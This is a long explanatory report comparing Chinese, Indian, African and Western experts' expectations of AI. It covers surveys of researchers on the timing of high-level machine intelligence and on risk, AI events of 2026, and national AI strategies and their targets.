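# How Chinese, Indian, African and Western experts differ in what they expect of AI

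## The four expert communities and the evidence about them

Experts in China, India, Africa and the West disagree about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at most kinds of work, what good this will do, which harms deserve attention first and who should control the technology. Each region's expert community consists of the researchers, engineers, policy analysts and officials who shape its professional debate about AI. "The West" here means the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union (EU), Australia and New Zealand, which often disagree with one another.

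These differences matter because governments negotiate about AI based on what their experts expect. Suppose two delegations sign a sentence about testing powerful AI systems. One expects systems that outdo human specialists within a few years, and the other expects a useful foreign product that most of its citizens cannot yet get. They probably still disagree on how strict the tests should be or who should pay for them. Even scientists who write a report together have different expectations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes broad agreement on the core findings, but also differences among contributors on how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate.

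### Basic terms

Some apparent disagreement comes from vocabulary. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though writers set different thresholds. Bengio and colleagues require equal or better performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a term from surveys of researchers, is a stricter standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That includes physical work (the same survey asked about folding laundry), and the machines must also cost less than the workers. A researcher can therefore expect AGI by 2030 and HLMI decades later without contradiction.

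*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by a mainly Chinese group of writers and contributors, also applies the term to leading specialised models and the robots and software agents that run on them. A rule on "frontier AI" would therefore cover more under the Chinese-led definition than under Bengio and colleagues' definition, which is limited to general-purpose systems. Both documents define an *open-weight model* as one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Compute* means the chips and data centres needed to train and run models.

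*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues add that the intentions may also be those of a specific community or of society as a whole, and choosing among these is a political matter between countries. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

### AI in December 2026

Older forecasts need to be read against what AI can do now. Bengio and colleagues recorded that, at the start of 2026, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. Models have since gone well beyond that, and they increasingly carry out work in research, industry and public services as well as producing text. American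 firms lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, first on 3 December, with 368 points on an index that places older and newer models on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) had put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 per cent. Kimi's December score is about 8 per cent below Fable's, but the two figures come from different dates and quite possibly different measures. Neither includes models that laboratories have not yet released.

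### Who the experts are and what they can use

China's expert community spans state bodies, universities and companies, and official forums bring them together. Contributors to the World Internet Conference report include staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a government research institute), the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Peking University, the big state telecoms operators, and firms such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. These experts have capable domestic models to study, but chips are a tighter constraint. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, say the United States has a major edge over China in access to the most advanced chips.

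The prominent voices in India come from government, the software industry and a smaller set of research groups. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, wrote one of the forewords to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the software trade association NASSCOM was among its reviewers. India trains many strong researchers, but a good number of them leave. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 11 per cent of the top researchers at US institutions in 2019 held first degrees from India, the same share as from the whole of Europe. The research base within India is thinner. No Indian institution appears among the leading ones in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, and India's share of elite researchers fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

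Africa has more than fifty states, but only a few are visible in the international debate. Bengio and colleagues list Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda as the African countries that nominated members to their advisory panel. Their reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company. Much of "the African view" in such documents therefore comes from people in a handful of capitals. Smart Africa, an alliance that coordinates digital policy across the continent, represents a wider group. A story in the NZ Herald quoted its director general, Lacina Koné, as telling reporters, "We have a computing divide at the heart of the AI revolution."

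The figures support Koné's view. Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data centre capacity, according to the World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025). Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that Africa and Latin America together have about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that only 32 countries have specialised AI data centres. Ownership is even more concentrated. American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, connect this to political power, noting that governments have begun to treat compute as a strategic resource, partly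 because they see it as a tool for governing AI. Use of AI is uneven too. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than one person in ten uses it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries.

Western experts are the best represented of the four communities, including as writers. Nearly all the institutions that supplied writers for the *International AI Safety Report* are Western; the clearest exception is Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. Indian and African experts took part mainly as panel members, advisers and reviewers. The World Internet Conference report reverses this arrangement, with writers from Chinese institutions and foreigners among the contributors. The West is a loose grouping. The EU, the United Kingdom and Canada are listed as nominating members to the safety report's advisory panel, as is China. The United States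 is not listed, although American universities and think tanks supplied many of the writers.

Access can change quickly, for allies as well as rivals. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, while some early testers, including the American company Cisco, kept a preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks after the block, the government eased the ban for some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). By 1 July it had lifted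 all the controls (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

The order lasted less than three weeks, but experts abroad drew longer-term lessons from it. Rieger (2026), writing from Canada in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, described shockwaves through the technology sector. In *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026), Indian specialists called the order a wake-up call. Their government began work on AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Open-weight models offer some protection because no government can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded, but running a large one still takes compute. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*,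 warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

People also move between the communities, which makes each one harder to count. Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that 57 per cent had taken their first degree in China, but only 41 per cent worked there. In contrast, 13 per cent had studied in the United States and 34 per cent worked there. The "Chinese" share of the conference therefore differs by 16 points depending on whether researchers are counted by first degree or by workplace, and a survey that sorts people by employer would count a Peking University graduate at Google under the United States.

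More Chinese graduates now stay at home, 69 per cent in 2025 against 57 per cent in 2022. Most of those who had already settled in America have stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who had worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and ten were at Chinese ones. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. Indian researchers also move abroad. The now-closed think tank MacroPolo (2020) found that 53 per cent of top-tier AI researchers worked outside the country of their first degree, and that people from China and India made up over half of this group. All these studies cover only technical researchers, and nobody has counted officials and policy analysts in the same way.

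### Expectations, hopes, targets and negotiating positions

An *expectation* is a belief about what will happen. It can include a probability and a date, and events can prove it wrong. For example, in late 2019 the researchers surveyed in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave a combined forecast of a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

A *hope* concerns what someone would like to happen. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, expressed the hope in another foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that AI would bring "security, opportunity and growth for every nation and every citizen", which is not a forecast. The EU's plan to invest €200 billion in AI, which TechRepublic's *Global Divide* mentions, is a *target*: a government commits itself to trying, but may privately doubt that it will succeed. A *negotiating position* is what a state asks of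 others. For example, as India prepared to host an international AI summit, Vaishnaw wrote in his foreword that fair access to compute and data is essential for India and the Global South. A government can soften such a demand during talks without any of its experts having changed their minds about AI.

Officials don't separate these. A minister who says AI will transform farming could be doing any of the four, and a reader can tell which only by looking for a probability, a budget line or a summit agenda.

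### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys of researchers come closest to recording expectations, because they ask for dates and probabilities under a fixed definition. Their weak point is who answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* drew its sample from everyone who had published at two major machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 people contacted (21 per cent) replied. An earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had a more lopsided sample. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the poll's 170 respondents ranked among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The conference participants might well lean towards early dates, and they were the keenest to reply. Samples are also very unequal by region.

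The surveys also differ in wording. The 2019 survey defined its target as machines that can do "every or almost every task" humans do now, without the condition that they do it more cheaply, so its dates are not strictly comparable with those for HLMI. At best, a survey shows what a particular set of publishing researchers believed in a particular year, which is little evidence of what the officials who negotiate believe.

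National strategies show what a government has chosen to fund and wants other governments and investors to notice. They consist largely of targets and positions, and an ambitious strategy is poor evidence that the government expects it to succeed.

Foresight exercises are structured studies of several possible futures, meant to inform decisions. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describe futures for 2030 in which progress stalls, slows, holds steady or speeds up dramatically. A set like this shows which futures a group takes seriously, but not which one it thinks likely, unless someone also asks for probabilities. Researchers can collect these with a *Delphi study*, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. If the answers converge, the panel may have learned from good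 arguments or its members may have drifted towards the majority, and the final numbers alone don't show which.

Public opinion polls measure what people outside the profession hope and fear, and therefore how freely politicians can act. They cannot show when a capability will arrive, and they are a poor substitute for expert opinion because the public can be optimistic while specialists are worried. Where few people have used AI, many respondents also know it mainly from the news.

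## What surveys of AI researchers show by region

The longest run of comparable forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, researchers whose first degree was from an Asian university expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than those whose first degree was from a North American one. The pattern is probably real, but it is weaker evidence about experts in China, India or Africa than it appears to be.

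### How the surveys work

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys invited only researchers who publish, not people who build AI products without publishing. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at five leading AI conferences and in one journal. They had working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) answered. The earlier rounds drew on only two conferences and had far fewer respondents, with 738 in 2022 and about half as many in 2016.

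A low response rate biases a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and their invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to select themselves. They then compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to reply as the average invitee. This would distort a regional comparison only if the researchers in Asia who didn't reply held different views from those who did.

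Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 gave usable forecasts for HLMI. Half of them saw three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI being feasible to reach each one. The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimated the probability that HLMI would be feasible by the end of each. Across all the timing questions, 206 people gave probabilities that fell as time went on, which is impossible, and Grace and colleagues discarded those answers.

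To combine the forecasts, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve Fᵢ(t), a cumulative gamma distribution, gives person i's probability that HLMI will arrive within t years. The group's curve is the plain average of the individual ones:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 per cent. F(t) is a *linear pool*, a weighted average of the respondents' estimates, and here every respondent has the same weight.

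Averaging researchers' forecasts can produce a figure that none of them gave. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90 per cent chance within 20 years and another gives it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent. Firm sceptics also have a large effect on the average. If a tenth of a group answers "never", the rest must average about 56 per cent before the whole group reaches 50. On its own, a region's late headline date therefore doesn't show whether most of its researchers are slightly cautious or a minority expects HLMI to take centuries.

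### Dates by region

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a large regional gap in researchers' forecasts in 2016. The sample as a whole gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, but the figure was 30 years for researchers with Asian first degrees and 74 for those with North American ones. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Seniority and citation counts did not predict researchers' forecasts.

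The 2016 respondents also estimated when machines would be able to take over particular jobs. On these questions the regional order was less tidy.

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 |

*Median years from 2016 until automation is feasible, by region of first degree, from* When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?

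Asian respondents gave earlier dates than North Americans in every row, though the difference for truck drivers was less than six months. Europeans gave the latest dates of the three groups for truck drivers and surgeons, but the earliest, by decades, for AI researchers. The Asian dates are also inconsistent. The date by which machines could do every occupation is five years earlier than the date for AI research, which is itself an occupation. Only 97 people worldwide answered the question about all occupations, so noise on this scale is unsurprising.

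By 2023 the sample was several times larger and everyone's forecast dates were earlier. In Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents as a whole gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, and those with Asian first degrees expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America, the region with the latest dates, whereas the 11-year gap in 2023 was between Asia and all other regions combined. Some of the narrowing comes from this change of comparison, but the published figures don't show how much.

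### How much weight the gap can bear

The Asian lead was repeated three times, so it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Its size is less certain, because small changes in the question changed the answers more than region did.

In 2023, respondents asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities put the same chance at 34 years, although the two questions are logically equivalent. Asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" had a much larger effect, moving the date from 2047 to 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain this, but the occupation question followed several about specific jobs, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. The group's date for HLMI also moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a larger change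 than the Asian lead.

This does not mean that the wording produced the regional gap. Grace and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, so each region should have received a similar mix. But the wording effect does show that researchers' dates are not firm. If an answer can double when the question is asked the other way round, an 11-year difference between two groups is poor evidence that they have different models of how AI will develop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that experts have no track record of forecasting AGI against which to calibrate their dates.

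Region made more difference to forecasts than question wording did in 2016, the reverse of the 2023 result. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a regression on the 2016 data. Its coefficients imply that, with the other factors held fixed, respondents with a North American first degree expected HLMI to take about 2.9 times as long as respondents with an Asian one did, and respondents with a European one expected it to take about 1.7 times as long. The question wording that drew later forecasts multiplied the years by only 1.4. The 2023 survey deserves more weight because it had far more respondents, but the opposite results are a reason not to treat either result as settled.

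The "Asia" category combines China and India, which differ greatly in compute, research base and politics. In the 2016 forecasts for HLMI, 36 of the 68 Asian respondents had first degrees from China and 20 had first degrees from India. Twenty people are too few for a reliable Indian forecast. The 2023 survey had 624 Asian respondents, but the published comparison groups them together, so its earlier date for Asia does not show what Indian researchers expect.

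Africans hardly appear in these surveys. Grace and colleagues plot a residual group, "Other Regions", with 72 respondents. The equivalent group in 2016 had 21 and covered the Middle East, South America, Africa and Oceania. If the later group has the same make-up, it combines Africans with Australians and New Zealanders, whose experts belong to the Western debate. Its results therefore can't show when African researchers expect HLMI.

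These surveys classify researchers by where they took their first degree, so the many Chinese and Indian graduates who now work abroad still count as Asian. The results may therefore be better evidence of how an Asian education or upbringing relates to forecasts than of what researchers working in China or India think.

The little evidence from inside China suggests more scepticism. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that participants who knew Chinese research circles described widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems which do AI research could dramatically speed up their own improvement. A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo thought it impossible or years away, and described Chinese companies as "very application oriented". The paper calls its international comparisons speculative,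 and this one rests on a few conversations. The scepticism doesn't contradict the surveys, since a person can expect HLMI fairly soon and still doubt that an explosion will follow. But it is a reason not to assume that researchers who work in China expect HLMI as early as those who studied there and left.

### Hope and fear in the same group

AI Impacts also asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity. In 2023 the median Asian respondent gave 15 per cent to "extremely good" outcomes, against 10 per cent in North America and elsewhere. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent everywhere. For outcomes that are bad on balance, the median was 10 per cent among Asians, 15 per cent among North Americans and 17.5 per cent among people from other regions. Asian respondents were thus more hopeful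 mainly because they gave less weight to moderately bad outcomes.

In separate questions, respondents were asked directly for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The Asian median was 10 per cent, and the North American and European medians were both 5 per cent.

That doubling should be read cautiously. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small group of respondents can tip a median from 5 to 10. Across the whole sample, the median was also either 5 or 10 per cent, depending on which of three similar wordings a person received, so the regional difference is no bigger than the effect of wording. Expectations about when HLMI will arrive may also contribute. Respondents must assume HLMI when they answer the five-outcome question, but in the direct questions they judge for themselves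 whether it will arrive, and one version covers only the next 100 years. Anyone who expects HLMI early has more reason to give a high figure on those direct questions.

It is safer to conclude that Asian-educated researchers expected more from AI than their Western-educated colleagues but were no less worried about extinction. Of all the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. A government's scientists may therefore be enthusiastic about AI and also support precautions against disaster, so a diplomat would be wrong to read their optimism as indifference to risk.

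Evidence from China fits this reading, though it comes from people outside the survey. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him, but its publisher, MIRI, is an American institute that wants international limits on advanced AI and had reason to look for such statements. The quotation shows that the worry exists among senior Chinese scientists, but not how many share it.

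### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) distrust surveys that ask researchers for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that questions about extinction leave little room for other concerns. Their own survey, in June and July 2024, asked researchers what they thought and let them answer one question in their own words.

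The sample was wider than that of AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers whose AI papers had been posted to an online repository, and analysed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who began the survey, while the responses they analysed amount to a little over 4 per cent of the invitations. Respondents were not paid, and with so few replies, a strong interest in the subject could easily have influenced who took part.

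Three per cent of respondents gave an answer about existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) and misinformation (9 per cent) were all more common answers. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, and it is a fair response to the claim that most AI researchers are preoccupied with it. It doesn't refute the AI Impacts medians, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, false information was the scenario most often rated a substantial or extreme concern, by 86 per cent of respondents.

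The UCL survey provides little information about when researchers expect AGI. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51 per cent of respondents thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24 per cent disagreed, but the question included no date. Researchers elsewhere have expressed more doubt about how AGI would be reached than about whether it would be. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI.

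The survey's spread across 92 countries does not fully make up for the narrowness of the AI Impacts data, because most respondents worked in rich countries, with 25 per cent in the United States, 29 per cent in the EU and 11 per cent in the United Kingdom. Another 8 per cent worked in China. Low- and middle-income countries accounted for 714 respondents, 60 per cent of them in China and India. That leaves about 285 for the other 45 such countries, and almost any African respondent must be among them. The questionnaire and the respondents' papers were in English only, so researchers who publish mainly in Chinese or French had little chance of taking part.

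Unlike AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL recorded where people work, which is a better guide to the professional debate they take part in. But when they tested whether worries differed between groups, they split the sample by gender, sector and three kinds of attitude, not by country. The 3 per cent is therefore a worldwide figure from a heavily Western sample. It does not prove that Chinese, African or Western researchers, taken separately, are relaxed about existential risk.

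### What researchers think of US–China rivalry

The survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* also covered politics. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports those answers, given by 524 researchers in the autumn of 2019. The researchers rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years, including the risk from US–China competition over AI.

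Respondents with Chinese first degrees rated the rivalry at 2.26 on average, those with American degrees at 1.90 and those with European degrees at 1.59. The difference between the Chinese and American groups was not statistically significant, so these data don't show that Chinese-trained researchers take the rivalry more seriously than American-trained ones. The gap between researchers and the public was much larger. Researchers overall gave the issue 1.77, the lowest score of 13 problems, while a sample of American adults gave it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their wording lowered the researchers' score, because a respondent may see the danger but doubt that careful management by companies and governments would help.

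Chinese-educated respondents had significantly more trust than American-educated ones in the Chinese government, the Chinese military and the companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. They also had more trust in Western companies. Where they lived may be part of the reason. So few respondents did their research in China that Zhang and colleagues left them out of the figures on trust in the two countries' militaries. The Chinese-educated researchers in this survey had largely chosen to work abroad, and they answered before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, so opinion inside China today could be quite different.

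### The old dates and the events of 2026

Many of the dates forecast in these surveys have passed or soon will. The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones by 2026, and the 2023 respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least even odds within ten years. For one of the six exceptions, AI Impacts asked when an AI system would solve, "without more input from humans", one of a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize). According to VentureBeat, respondents gave this even odds of happening by around 2050, 27 years after the survey.

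Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, including a computer-checked version. OpenAI's method was close to the survey's wording. The company set an unreleased model to work on all six Millennium problems then open, and up to 10,000 simultaneous copies reached the Navier–Stokes answer in about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

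OpenAI's result may have drawn indirectly on human work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said its researchers and agents saw none of this work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped to improve its models. Ten weeks later Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search himself, so this proof fits the survey's condition less well. Whichever result is counted, the 2023 researchers' forecast was more than two decades too late.

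Specialists still disagreed in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a survey from that year in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

The missed forecast on the mathematics question favours early dates in general, but it does not show whether researchers with Asian degrees, who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, were more accurate. Grace and colleagues compare regions on HLMI but not on the mathematics question, so their paper cannot show which group came closer. HLMI also requires many abilities that mathematics does not. For example, another of the 2023 milestones was wiring a new house, and a proof about prime numbers is not evidence about how soon AI could do that.

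Recent Western forecasts are far earlier than anything in the AI Impacts series. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. By October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was two to three years away (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). All three men run companies that benefit when people believe AGI is near, and each defines AGI in his own way.

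In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts had barely changed since its previous update. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They changed their forecasts because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, although METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected their own job to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on region.

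These forecasts are not directly comparable with HLMI forecasts, since an AI system could replace AI researchers long before any machine can do surgery or lay cables cheaply. They also come from a handful of people who share a model, and one new estimate changed them substantially within three months. Still, they draw on evidence that nobody had in 2023, so I would not treat the AI Impacts date of 2047 as equally current.

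There is less evidence of this kind for China. Chan, in *Does China care about AGI?*, finds that Chinese technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, while policymakers seem much less occupied with a race towards it than their American counterparts. This doesn't show when they expect AGI to arrive. The latest figures comparing Asian-educated and Western-educated researchers date from October 2023, before any of the events that led the American forecasters to change their forecasts. The difference between an Asian forecast from that survey and a Californian one from November 2026 would mostly reflect three years of progress in AI, and the 11-year gap may since have closed, widened or reversed.

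## What national strategies expect AI to deliver

Governments are far more willing to give figures for AI's economic effects than a year for AGI. In their strategies they promise industrial output, adoption rates, chips and jobs, usually with a deadline, so outsiders can check these promises more easily than researchers' forecasts.

Three documents guide China's AI policy: the long-range AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2017, its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In India, the cabinet approved a spending programme called the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, and in 2025 the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published studies of growth and jobs. The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, and governments meeting in Kigali issued the Africa Declaration on AI in April 2025. The main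 Western documents all date from 2025: the US AI Action Plan, the EU's AI Continent and Apply AI plans, and the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

| Strategy | Benefit or target | Main route | What could prevent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 plan | Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan by 2030; world's main AI innovation centre | Research first, then industry | Weak basic theory, chips and talent |
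| China, AI Plus | Smart devices and AI agents above 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Use across the economy and public services | Scarce capital, local waste |
| China, 15th Five-Year Plan | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | Wide use, domestic chips, pooled compute | US export controls |
| IndiaAI Mission | At least 10,000 AI chips for shared use | Subsidised compute, Indian models, training | Small budget |
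| NITI Aayog studies | $500–600 billion of extra GDP by 2035; up to 4 million jobs in five years | Adoption in existing industries | Job losses in software services |
| African Union strategy | Phased work from 2025 to 2030, with no headline sum | Farming, health, education, public services | Lack of power, data, skills and money |
| Africa Declaration | $60 billion fund | Shared compute, data and talent | Raising the money |
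| US AI Action Plan | Global dominance, with no growth figure or date | Private research, infrastructure, adoption, exports | Regulation, weak grid, slow adoption |
| EU plans | €200 billion of investment; data centre capacity tripled in five to seven years | Public compute, adoption in industry | Low uptake, foreign suppliers |
| UK plan | Twentyfold increase in public compute by 2030 | Compute, public services, domestic firms | Electricity prices, grid delays |

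*The last column combines obstacles that governments acknowledge with those that outside critics raise.*

The strategies differ as much in their units as in their amounts. China gives figures for devices and factories, India for GDP and jobs, and the EU and UK for compute. The largest African figure is money that has yet to be raised. The American government gives no economic total, and it can do without one because its companies already spend more than any public programme in the table.

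### China: from building an industry to using it

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called on officials to seek breakthroughs in theory first, then turn them into products and build an industry around those products. The plan set three targets for the size of the "core" AI industry: 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It also listed China's weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and a supply of top talent "far from meeting demand".

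By official figures, China passed the 2030 industry target five years early. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, valued the core industry in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $174 billion, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the goal for 2025. However, the figure depends heavily on what counts as AI. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports an estimate in which applications make up 55 per cent of the industry, and almost any software firm can now describe its product as an AI application. The plan also aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it sets no numerical target for this. American models still lead, so China has not yet met that goal.

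By 2025 China's emphasis had moved from making AI to using it. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its proposals include farm robots, virtual teachers and AI in public tendering. Sheehan explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the formula of a technology plus a sector comes from the 2015 "Internet Plus" plan. The policy's targets and six fields do not mention AGI.

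The main targets are percentages for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents. They are hard to verify because the State Council does not say what they are percentages of, which could be households, companies or devices in use.

Official progress reports don't settle the question, because they measure other things. In December 2026 a ministry official said that more than 30 per cent of major manufacturers used AI and that companies had shipped over 100 million smart devices in the first half of the year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). A day earlier, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) had cited a state planning agency figure of more than 80 per cent penetration in "key industries". A single AI tool somewhere in an industry might satisfy the planning agency's measure but not the ministry's. The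 manufacturing figure also shows no sign of change, since Li had already reported "more than 30 percent" for the end of 2025 among firms above a certain turnover.

A follow-up policy for manufacturing is more concrete. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, commits the government to selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The government also plans to apply three to five general-purpose large models widely in factories and to develop specialised models for every manufacturing sector.

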